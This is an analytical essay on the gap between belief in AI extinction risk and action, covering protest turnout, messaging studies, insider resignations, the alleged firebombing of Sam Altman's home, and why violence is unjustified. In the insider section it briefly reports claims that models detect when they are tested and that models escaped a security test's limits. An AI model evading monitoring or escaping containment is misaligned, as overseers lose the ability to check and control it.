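Most people who believe in the risk rarely think about it, and those who do see little that one person could achieve. The belief-action gap, the difference between how serious people say a risk is and what they do about it, is very large for AI. In Public First's September 2026 poll, 17% of US adults, equivalent to about 45 million people, said it was "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. The same month, about two dozen protesters came to a rally against AI in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

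### How many people take part?

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI, has grown quickly. Two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). About 60 joined a later protest against the company over the release of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. In February 2026, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers in London and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that a rally on November 21 drew around 1,000 people.

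Protests in San Francisco have not grown in this way. Nearly 200 people marched past the offices of AI companies there in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). Two dozen came to the September rally, nine days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that people around the world read. About two dozen also came to OpenAI's office on October 20, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The two later events were on a Thursday morning and a Tuesday, when most people are at work, so more would probably have come on a weekend.

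The October rally was part of a national walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses. Total turnout would have been 1,200 if each had drawn two dozen people, and even 1,000 people at each would have been only about one in 900 of the 45 million.

Fewer people protest because they fear extinction than even these crowds suggest. At the OpenAI rally, KQED reported signs about unelected technology companies and the water that data centers use. Pull The Plug's sign-up page for a London march on December 5, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but not extinction. This mixture of causes can put off the people who are most afraid of extinction. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by someone who believes that everyone will die if AI companies build superintelligence, but who is otherwise enthusiastic about AI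 and thinks the worry about water is dumb. The February march in London was their first protest, and it left them with mixed feelings.

Easier kinds of action attract more people. Foot reports that tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in the days after Coxon's warning. If that means at least 20,000, no more than one in twenty of them can have attended the November rally.

Few people go further than marching. In September 2025, a handful went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. PauseAI's *PauseCon US* invited volunteers to come to Washington in 2026 to learn how to lobby and then meet the staff of their representatives and senators. PauseAI has also been short of money. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked how PauseAI was telling its volunteers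 that it had funds only until October.

A small movement can still have influence. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes how the group got 63 British politicians to sign an open letter. No more than about a year earlier, its largest protest to date had drawn fewer than 50 people. Turnout is a poor measure of what worried people achieve, even though it measures how many of them act.

### Would a different message work?

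Perhaps campaigners are talking about the wrong thing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that they should talk about jobs and children instead of existential risk. The team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last.

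The team wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their representative, but the test gave participants no petition to sign and measured what they found compelling. The team's focus groups suggest that this can be quite different from what makes people act. Participants in those groups cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely saw losing one as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore be rather bad at getting people to contact a politician.

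The format also measures only the messages' relative strength. One theme has to come last even if all six would lead everyone to protest, or none would lead anyone to. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower the theme's average a lot, as a single line about an AI therapist largely did for mental health. Existential risk did badly with most groups, but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six, so the abstract's description of it as the worst theme "across all demographics" is slightly overstated.

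The team may have had reasons to favour either result. Its members work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to talk to the public about AI risk, the campaigning agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want stronger regulation and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so if they had only wanted to confirm their own beliefs, they would have found that messages about extinction work. But Seismic had already published research on the public's everyday concerns about AI, and the paper argues at length that extinction can't engage people before it presents the test. The team also wrote the messages. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, but a test with messages written by PauseAI would be a useful check. The online summary of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory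 change", but a ranking of slogans can't establish that.

The paper offers three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. The test didn't measure any of these, but its results fit the last reason best, since people can easily relate jobs and children to their own lives. The results fit the first reason poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and probably remind people of death at least as much.

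Since the test, Coxon's warning about extinction has been followed by the largest wave of sign-ups in PauseAI UK's history, which complicates the result. The news at the time was also full of AI agents hacking companies, so the sign-ups can't all be attributed to the warning. But the test covered only anonymous slogans, which are very different from a warning by a researcher who gives up his job over the risk.

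### How much of the belief is real?

Many people who tell pollsters that AI will probably end humanity may not firmly believe it, which could explain part of the gap between belief and action. Rethink Priorities worried in 2023 that polls on AI risk were collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked.

Its own survey that year gives good reason to think so. In a YouGov poll shortly before, 44% of Americans had said that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities instead asked people to pick the single most likely cause of extinction from a list, and only an estimated 4% picked AI, against 42% for nuclear war. Because humanity can go extinct only once, anyone who gives AI more than a 50% chance of causing it must consider AI the most likely cause, so at most about 4% of adults can have consistently held that view. Others could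 have given AI a smaller but still frightening chance, but the size of a protest is much less puzzling when compared with 4% of adults than with 44%.

These figures are old, and more people probably believe in the risk today. Shallow answers also can't explain everyone's inaction. The person who wrote about the February march is plainly sincere, but had never been to a protest before.

### Low salience

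AI risk has low salience, meaning that it is seldom on people's minds and has little weight in their choices, whatever opinion they give when asked. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and they considered AI less pressing than problems including unemployment, war, mental health and climate change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even around famous warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

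The same contrast appeared in 2023. In YouGov's poll, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 28% worried at least a fair amount, including less than 10% who worried a lot. Even if all of that 28% were concerned about extinction, about four in ten of those concerned about extinction would have worried little or not at all from day to day.

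Low salience especially weakens an issue's influence in elections. Someone who ranks AI fifth among the country's problems will usually vote for the candidate they prefer on the first four, so a politician who knows this can ignore AI with little risk of losing that vote.

If low salience is the main obstacle, more attention should lead to more action, and September 2026 was a rough test of this. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days, according to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Tens of thousands of people then signed up to a campaign that had existed for three years. Some of them may have changed their minds about the risk rather than just been reminded of it, but the sign-ups still suggest that many people had been willing to do something that takes a minute and hadn't got around to it. The rally in San Francisco nine days later suggests that attention alone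 doesn't get people to spend a morning at a protest.

### Eight lives, or one cent

Doubt that one person can make a difference is a more serious obstacle to anything that costs time or money. Suppose going on a march lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, this saves

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8

lives in expectation, which is more than most people save in a lifetime. But the marcher's own chance of dying falls by only one in a billion. When US government agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million. Taking $10 million as a round number, the marcher's own safety has improved by one cent's worth, which won't pay for the bus.

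The result is very different for someone who cares even slightly about other people. If the marcher values a stranger's life at $10,000, a thousandth of the value they place on their own, saving eight lives is worth $80,000 to them.

| The march lowers extinction risk by | Lives saved in expectation | Value to someone who cares only about themselves | Value to someone who counts strangers at a thousandth |
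|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 | 1 cent | $80,000 |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | A thousandth of a cent | $80 |
| One in a quadrillion | 0.000008 | Practically nothing | 8 cents |

So fear for their own lives almost never gives people a good reason to march, however frightened they are. The case for marching depends on how much they care about others and how much the march would change. A little altruism is enough to justify it in the top row, but even a lot isn't in the bottom row.

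One in a billion isn't an absurd figure. Suppose 100,000 people campaign for an international treaty, their campaign raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point, and the treaty would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Together they have lowered the risk by one in 10,000, or one in a billion each. But all of these inputs are guesses. If the campaign does a thousandth as much good, the middle row applies. If it backfires, for instance by slowing down careful companies more than reckless ones, it leads to more deaths instead of saving lives. Marchers will never find out which row applied to them.

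The table doesn't include a person's p(doom). It limits how much an action can achieve, since nobody can lower a 1% risk by more than one percentage point, but as with support for a pause, the share of the risk that the action removes matters just as much. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a day of campaigning removes a ten-millionth of it would expect that day to save eight lives, while someone at 50% who thinks it's too late would expect to save none. This alone should make the link between alarm and action loose, even among perfectly rational people.

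It is less certain whether people reason this way about AI. Billet and colleagues found a link between a feeling of personal control and support for extreme action, which is consistent with this reasoning, but people can support an action in a survey without having to take part in it.

People worried about AI also have unusually little they can do at home. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that his campaign asks for something easier than climate campaigners do, because people wouldn't have to cut their energy use. That makes the policy easier to accept, but someone worried about the climate can at least insulate the house or stop flying. For someone worried about extinction from AI, the options are mostly politics, donations or a change of career, and each of these helps only if it changes what companies and governments do.

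### Do people think others don't care?

The only direct evidence is against the idea that people do little because they think almost no one else is worried. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans what share of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The median guess was about 13% and the average guess about 18%, both higher than the true figure of about 9%.

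However, people can't underestimate 9% by much, and belief in the risk has probably spread since then. If people still guess 13% or 18%, their guesses may now be far too low. The question was also about what others believe, not whether they would act. A person can know that millions are worried and still expect to be one of 24 people protesting outside OpenAI.

Another possibility, raised by Rethink Priorities, is that some respondents hid their own belief to avoid seeming unhinged, and that their guesses about other people were more honest. If so, the problem would be embarrassment, and it would have shrunk in September 2026, when senior researchers began expressing the same belief in public.

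### Leaving it to somebody else

Trust in the people in charge is a poor explanation. In Seismic's survey, 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. The Quinnipiac and Annenberg surveys also found little trust in AI companies' leaders or in the government's regulation of AI.

But people can leave a job to others without trusting them to do it well. If campaigners prevent a catastrophe, everybody benefits, including people who did nothing, so a purely selfish person will always let others do the work. Economists call this free riding, and it is the case shown in the table's one-cent column. It applies to every campaign for a public good, so it doesn't explain why AI should attract fewer people than other causes. The argument is even weaker for someone with a little altruism, because other people's efforts make one's own unnecessary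 only if many people take part, and a rally of two dozen is small.

Some people may have seen politicians react and concluded that the matter was in hand. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Britain's first secretary of state, Louise Haigh, said the government needed to "heed the warnings". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions a former British minister's call for a multinational treaty on superintelligent AI and a US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. These responses could reasonably have reassured a worried voter, though they were still far from a treaty.

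Many people also have mixed feelings about AI. In the 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. Someone who thinks AI might cure their mother's cancer but might also kill everyone has a reason to do nothing, and that reason has little to do with salience, doubt or other people.

### Those who know most

Most of these explanations don't apply to the staff of AI companies. They think about AI all day, know the arguments, and are close enough to the decisions that one person might influence them. Yet people who seem to agree about the danger make opposite choices.

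Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He resigned on September 8, 2026, with a series of posts accusing both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one, but he stayed at the company.

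Coxon explained his reasons to Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure to make it do so eventually, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models can now detect when people are testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports Coxon saying that incidents such as the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped the limits of a security test, helped persuade him to speak out.

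He left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have vested after six. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, which would lose value if his warning frightened investors or regulators, so the stake is hardly a reason to doubt him.

The usual argument for staying is that other companies would build the same technology less carefully. Coxon attributed this reasoning to Anthropic, and he thinks it has some force but gets out of hand. He described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody slows down. The marchers in San Francisco in March asked each company to commit to pausing if all the other leading ones did, which wouldn't require any of them to fall behind. By September, more than 1,300 AI workers had also signed the July letter asking the US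 government to help slow development, according to Maxwell. Many people at these companies therefore seem to think that it would be good for the companies to stop together, but that one stopping alone would achieve little.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar position. According to paddo, he wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. That seems too quick, because two people who both put the risk at 10% can still disagree about factual questions, such as whether a rival would take Anthropic's place if it stopped, or whether Anthropic's caution makes the rest of the industry more cautious.

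The kind of work also matters. Pretraining makes models more capable, so if Coxon thought that more capable models were the danger, doing his job well added to it. Hubinger's job is to make models safer. If he left, Anthropic would replace him, perhaps with someone less worried or less able, so his impact is the difference between what he does and what his replacement would do. If that difference lowers the risk of extinction by even one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. It would be strange to say that he believes in the risk but does little about it.

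There are two good replies. First, safety researchers may help a company sell its products and recruit idealistic staff, and so speed up the race they fear. Second, it's suspiciously convenient when the most altruistic choice also comes with shares in one of the world's most valuable companies. Hubinger's reasons could be sincere and correct, but he might have found them persuasive even if they were wrong. Outsiders can't tell whether self-interest swayed him, and he may find it hard to tell too.

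Some security specialists would question whether either man has drawn the right lesson from the year's break-ins. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits told Hall that these had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the place to start because alignment looks much harder. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less comfortable, pointing out that thousands of coordinated agents could eventually find a way through. Hall adds that existing defenses were developed against human attackers, who, unlike AI agents, need sleep.

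Coxon's resignation probably did more to spread the alarm than anything he could have done by staying, but a colleague who resigned next couldn't count on the same attention. Other researchers had already left AI companies over safety, and Coxon's posts got 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI, according to paddo. Hubinger's reply also spread widely, partly because he still worked at the company Coxon had left. Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout, quoted his estimate on its sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

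## Does belief in AI extinction lead people to support or commit violence?

Belief in AI extinction very rarely leads people to commit violence. In Public First's September 2026 poll, 17% of US adults, or about 45 million people, called it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. One serious attack, in April 2026, seems connected with fear of extinction, and the accused's lawyer says his client was psychotic at the time. It is unknown whether the belief makes people more likely to approve of violence, because no published survey appears to have measured both in the same people.

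### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to SFist (2026), it hit a security gate, guards put out the fire, and no one was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters the same day.

Federal prosecutors allege that he came to San Francisco to kill Altman and told people at the headquarters that he would burn it down and kill anyone inside. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he was carrying a document called "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article on AI and political violence, adds that investigators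 found online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

No court has yet established any of this. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Rodriguez (2026), *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and of possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes firebombs. In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. In April she had called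 the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

If the allegations are true, fear of extinction probably played some part in the attack, but it's hard to say how much. Someone can be psychotic and hold a belief that millions of people share. Illness might determine whether a person acts on a fear they got from the news or the people around them. The document ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine", an idea that doesn't come from the literature on AI alignment.

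The accused had been on the fringes of the campaign against AI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI says that none of them explicitly called for violence. One from December 2025 read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many campaigners could have written the same thing about lawful action, such as phoning a senator, though it looks ominous after the attack.

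He also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a smaller group, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it told him yes and that he then stopped using the forum. Both groups condemned the attack and say he was never a member. The Soufan Center, a security research organization, says in *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) that he had joined a group seeking a pause and posted "regularly", which seems to overstate his involvement.

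The Soufan Center also thinks his online history shows that he moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of an existential threat, and finally to praise for martyrdom. He may therefore have known the risk arguments better than most people, but nobody has published a test of what he knew.

Police have considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, which is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

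### Threats against AI companies

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, 27, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people". No attack followed, and the public evidence of the threat is the callers' accounts.

Kirchner was much more involved in the movement than Moreno-Gama. He had belonged to PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, expelled him and Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to break the law in their protests. The two then founded Stop AI in 2024. Goldman reports that Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of Stop AI's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed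 to nonviolence.

Other threats have less or nothing to do with extinction. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, found police records of several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In one case, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for what he claimed was a theft. In another, a man entered Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack on Altman's home and told a guard that someone was going to kill one of the company's executives. He said he had come to warn them, and police didn't arrest him. Counting every such incident as violence by people who fear extinction would greatly exaggerate the problem.

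### Violence over data centers

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a data center in a residential neighborhood. Reports on violence against AI often discuss the two cases together, but the note didn't mention extinction. People usually oppose data centers because of electricity bills, noise and water pollution, and someone with these complaints may well think superintelligence is a fantasy.

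The Soufan Center studied anti-AI posts on social media, partly by hand and partly with software. It found that a small but growing number were violent, and that the most common threat was to sabotage data centers. Most of the anger was about jobs, wealth and the quality of life near data centers. The Center doesn't report how many posts were violent, so it's unclear how fast the number is growing.

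Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI causes a particular kind of grievance because nobody is clearly responsible for the harm. If an algorithm rejects someone's benefits claim, its designers may have finished it months earlier without knowing the person existed. The victim may then blame whoever is most visible, such as an executive or a local politician. This could help explain the shots at Gibson's house, but it fits the fear of extinction poorly. People with that fear don't have to search for someone to blame, because a few famous companies openly say they are building very powerful AI, and some of their leaders have warned that it could kill everyone.

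According to the Soufan Center, Veilleux-Lepage also expects attackers to turn to local officials as executives improve their security. The center thinks this is already happening, but the shots at Gibson's house are poor evidence for it, since they came before the attack on Altman's home.

*Beyond Misuse* is a theoretical article that doesn't test its ideas on a representative dataset or try to predict how much violence there will be. It warns against treating skepticism about AI as a sign of extremism.

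### If everyone will die, is anything allowed?

Some people think that anyone who sincerely expects extinction should approve of violence. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Building superhuman AI will probably kill everyone.
- Preventing everyone's death is worth almost any cost.
- Violence against the people building it would help to prevent everyone's death.
- Violence against them is therefore justified.

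An attacker could use this argument as an excuse, and a skeptic could reverse it to claim that campaigners can't really believe what they say, since nearly all of them are peaceful. Both uses fail if the third premise is false. That premise is about politics and technology, so a person can be certain of extinction and still think that violence would do nothing to prevent it.

A measure seems worthwhile when p × e × L > C, so high stakes alone aren't enough. If *L* is the death of everyone, the left side can seem larger than any *C*, but it is negative if *e*, the share of the risk that the measure removes, is negative. If an attack makes extinction even slightly more likely, a larger *L* makes the attack worse. An attack that raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion causes eight deaths in expectation, in addition to anyone it kills directly.

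There are good reasons to think *e* is zero or negative. Several companies in more than one country are developing advanced AI, and each could replace a dead executive within weeks. Frightened employees might resign, but others would take their jobs, and the companies would probably become more secretive and less willing to listen to critics.

Violence also discredits peaceful campaigners. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when someone attacked Altman's home. She told Goldman that people began asking her about the attacker as soon as she landed, and that she felt "really smeared" by the connection. She had wanted to talk about "democratic change through democratic means". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members worried that people would associate them with the attack.

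The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, though. Five months later, about half of Americans supported a pause, and PauseAI's British campaign was getting more sign-ups than ever. A successful assassination might have harmed the cause much more than a failed attack that injured no one.

Many people would reject the argument even if they thought violence would work, because they think it's wrong to kill someone to achieve a good result. This is enough in ordinary cases, such as when a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. But some philosophers who accept this limit think it no longer applies when enough lives are at stake, and human extinction would exceed almost any threshold they might choose. People who hold this view need a further reason not to attack AI companies, such as the lack of any good evidence that attacks would help. Self-defense is also a limited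 justification, since it usually requires an imminent threat and no peaceful way to avoid it.

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said that a man could have lost his life over "differences of opinion", according to KPRC (2026). That is reasonable for a prosecutor to say, but it won't persuade someone who thinks Altman is about to kill their children. A better reply is that they could be wrong, and that others with the same evidence have reached very different conclusions.

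This is especially important when one person can act without anyone else's agreement. Suppose 1,000 people independently consider whether an attack would help, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it would. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

So if everyone acts on their own judgment, an attack is almost certain, even though 99% of people can be expected to judge correctly. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The usual solution is for individuals to hold back unless others with the same goals agree that they should act, and the organizations that campaign against AI clearly don't agree to attacks.

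Laws and treaties avoid most of these problems. A law can bind every company in a country, and a treaty can bind several countries, so no developer has to stop alone and fall behind. As with other laws, governments would ultimately use force against companies that broke them, but only after a public decision that voters and courts could reverse. Violence by individuals could make such laws harder to pass, because politicians don't want to appear to reward it.

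Sizemore argued that the attack made nonviolent organizing "all the more important", because organizing would "give people something other than violence to do". Her view is plausible but hard to test. Kirchner allegedly suggested abandoning nonviolence even though Stop AI had given him plenty to do.

### Does talk of doom cause violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blames campaigners for spreading fear. She told Goldman that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose, can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric", even if nobody explicitly calls for violence. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as one of the people who keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She thinks it "should not be surprising" when someone then takes extreme action. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated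 violence.

Weiss-Blatt is probably at least partly right. If enough people hear that a handful of companies will soon kill everyone, some of them will be violent or seriously ill, and one may decide to attack a company. The same is true of many other alarming messages, including warnings about climate change and accusations that a politician is destroying democracy. Whether people should stop spreading such messages depends largely on whether the messages are true. If the chance of extinction is 10%, keeping quiet to avoid a small risk of violence would be a terrible mistake, but if it's one in a million, campaigners are frightening people for very little benefit.

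People at AI companies give these warnings too, not just campaigners. Altman and other executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. After the attack, he said that "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but he also suggested that a negative profile of him in *The New Yorker* may have played a role. An Anthropic manager's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone probably frightened at least as many people in September 2026 as anything PauseAI published that month.

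Campaigners have at least a practical reason to word their warnings carefully. "This company's work could kill everyone, so governments should stop it" gives people something lawful to do, while "These people are murdering your children" is about equally alarming but accuses individuals. Nobody seems to have tested whether the second kind of message makes people more supportive of violence, but campaigners would lose little by avoiding it.

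Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book about anti-technology extremism, takes a different view from Weiss-Blatt. He told Goldman that groups that want to eradicate technology violently are clearly distinct from those that want regulation or a pause, and that "it's easy to conflate" them. According to *Beyond Misuse*, he places the violent groups in three movements: insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. He also distinguishes material grievances against technology, such as losing a job, from grievances about the loss of meaning or identity and from existential ones, which treat technology as a threat to humanity, nature or civilization.

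Fear of AI extinction belongs to the existential type, but most people who have it share little with Lubrano's three movements. Someone who wants to pause advanced AI may welcome vaccines, solar panels and today's chatbots, while an eco-extremist who wants to destroy industrial civilization would object to AI even if it were safe. The distinction therefore helps in judging organizations, but it is less useful for judging individuals. For example, Moreno-Gama, who is accused of attacking Altman's home, had visited the forums of two groups that reject violence.

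Lubrano advises talking to anti-AI groups instead of dismissing them. He points out that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody addressed their concerns. Veilleux-Lepage similarly argues that violence becomes more likely when people see real harm and no legitimate way to stop it. If they are right, treating campaigners as potential terrorists could make violence more likely. But these theories explain movements with shared grievances better than a single attacker, particularly one who may have been psychotic.

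Comparing the number of attacks before and after a burst of publicity won't settle whether publicity leads to violence, because attacks are too rare. If publicity doubled the rate from one a year to two, the chance of a three-month period without any attack would fall only from 78% to 61%. An autumn without attacks after the warnings of September 2026 would therefore be very weak evidence that the warnings were harmless.

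### Surveys of support for violence

Terrorism researchers have mostly studied how extremists might use AI, not how people might attack those who build it, as Veilleux-Lepage and the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* both point out. This may be one reason there is no good survey on whether p(doom), or knowledge of the risk arguments, predicts approval of violence. Billet and colleagues' study of apocalyptic beliefs comes closest, but it covered many threats besides AI and asked about overthrowing the government, which needn't be violent.

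General surveys show that far more Americans call political violence justified than expect to commit any. In 2022, Garen Wintemute and colleagues surveyed 8,620 US adults for *Views of democracy and society and support for political violence in the USA*. About a third said violence was usually or always justified to achieve at least one of 17 political objectives. About 1% thought it very or extremely likely that, in the next few years, they would shoot someone in a situation where they believed political violence was justified.

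Both figures probably overstate the danger. A list of 17 objectives gives people 17 chances to say yes, and 1% of US adults is more than 2.5 million people, far more than have ever shot anyone for political reasons. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people for *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022). When they specified what they meant by violence and accounted for inattentive respondents, they found that about 2.9% of Americans supported partisan violence. Earlier studies had typically found about 18.5%.

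Inattentive respondents could also create a false link between fear of AI and support for violence. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether extinction from AI is almost certain and whether violence against AI companies is justified. Among the 900 who pay attention, 10% say yes to the first question and 2% to the second, with no link between the two answers. The other 100 answer at random, so half say yes to each question.

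| | People | Say violence is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Say extinction is almost certain | 140 | 19% |
| Don't say so | 860 | 5% |

A survey on AI that doesn't check whether respondents are paying attention could make people who expect extinction appear four times as likely to support violence, even if careless respondents account for the whole difference. Westwood and colleagues found that inattentive respondents had inflated the links between support for violence and other characteristics by a factor of about four.

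### One in 45 million

Even without such a survey, the number of believers puts a limit on how often belief leads to violence. If 45 million American adults think it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, and one of them has carried out a serious attack because of that belief, the rate is one in 45 million. If there have been ten attackers, it is one in 4.5 million. By comparison, Americans commit roughly one killing a year for every 20,000 people, so a random group of 45 million would commit about 2,000 killings a year for reasons unrelated to AI.

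Many of the 45 million may not hold the belief very firmly, so a smaller group might be a better comparison:

| Who counts as a believer | Number of people | Rate if one of them is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who told Public First it was "almost certain" | 45 million | 1 in 45 million |
| A tenth of them, if the rest didn't mean it | 4.5 million | 1 in 4.5 million |
| A hypothetical 20,000 people deeply involved with the issue | 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

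The last row is much less reassuring than the others, but it's also the least reliable because its rate is calculated from a single case. With one attacker among 20,000 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 800,000 to one in 3,600. It's also doubtful whether someone who posted 34 messages in two years belongs in the group. If he doesn't, the group contains no attackers. Kirchner certainly would belong, but he is accused of making a threat, not of carrying out an attack.

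Belief in extinction is therefore almost useless for identifying dangerous people. If police gave all 45 million believers a test that correctly classified 99% of people as dangerous or harmless, it would wrongly flag about 450,000 of them and find perhaps one or two attackers. A specific threat or a list of targets is much better evidence that someone is dangerous than a high estimate of extinction risk.

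A low rate doesn't prove that the belief has no effect, however. The belief could make a person ten times as likely to attack someone and still leave the chance below one in a million. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare believers with similar people who don't share the belief, and count violence of every kind. Counting only attacks on AI companies would bias the result, since people who aren't worried about AI have little reason to attack them. A violent person who becomes afraid of AI might attack an AI company instead of another target, which wouldn't mean that fear of extinction had made the country more violent.

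Case studies of attackers can't answer this either, because researchers choose the cases after the violence has happened. Moreno-Gama became interested in AI safety, grew afraid of extinction, joined a server and wrote that it was time to act. Most of these steps are common among campaigners, though in hindsight they look like a path to violence. Nobody writes case studies of people who took all of them and then lobbied peacefully.

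Stop AI's two founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, offer a slightly better comparison. Both left PauseAI because they wanted to break the law, and both protested against the same company. Kirchner allegedly threatened to murder people, while Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office and went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Belief in the risk probably doesn't explain why they acted differently.
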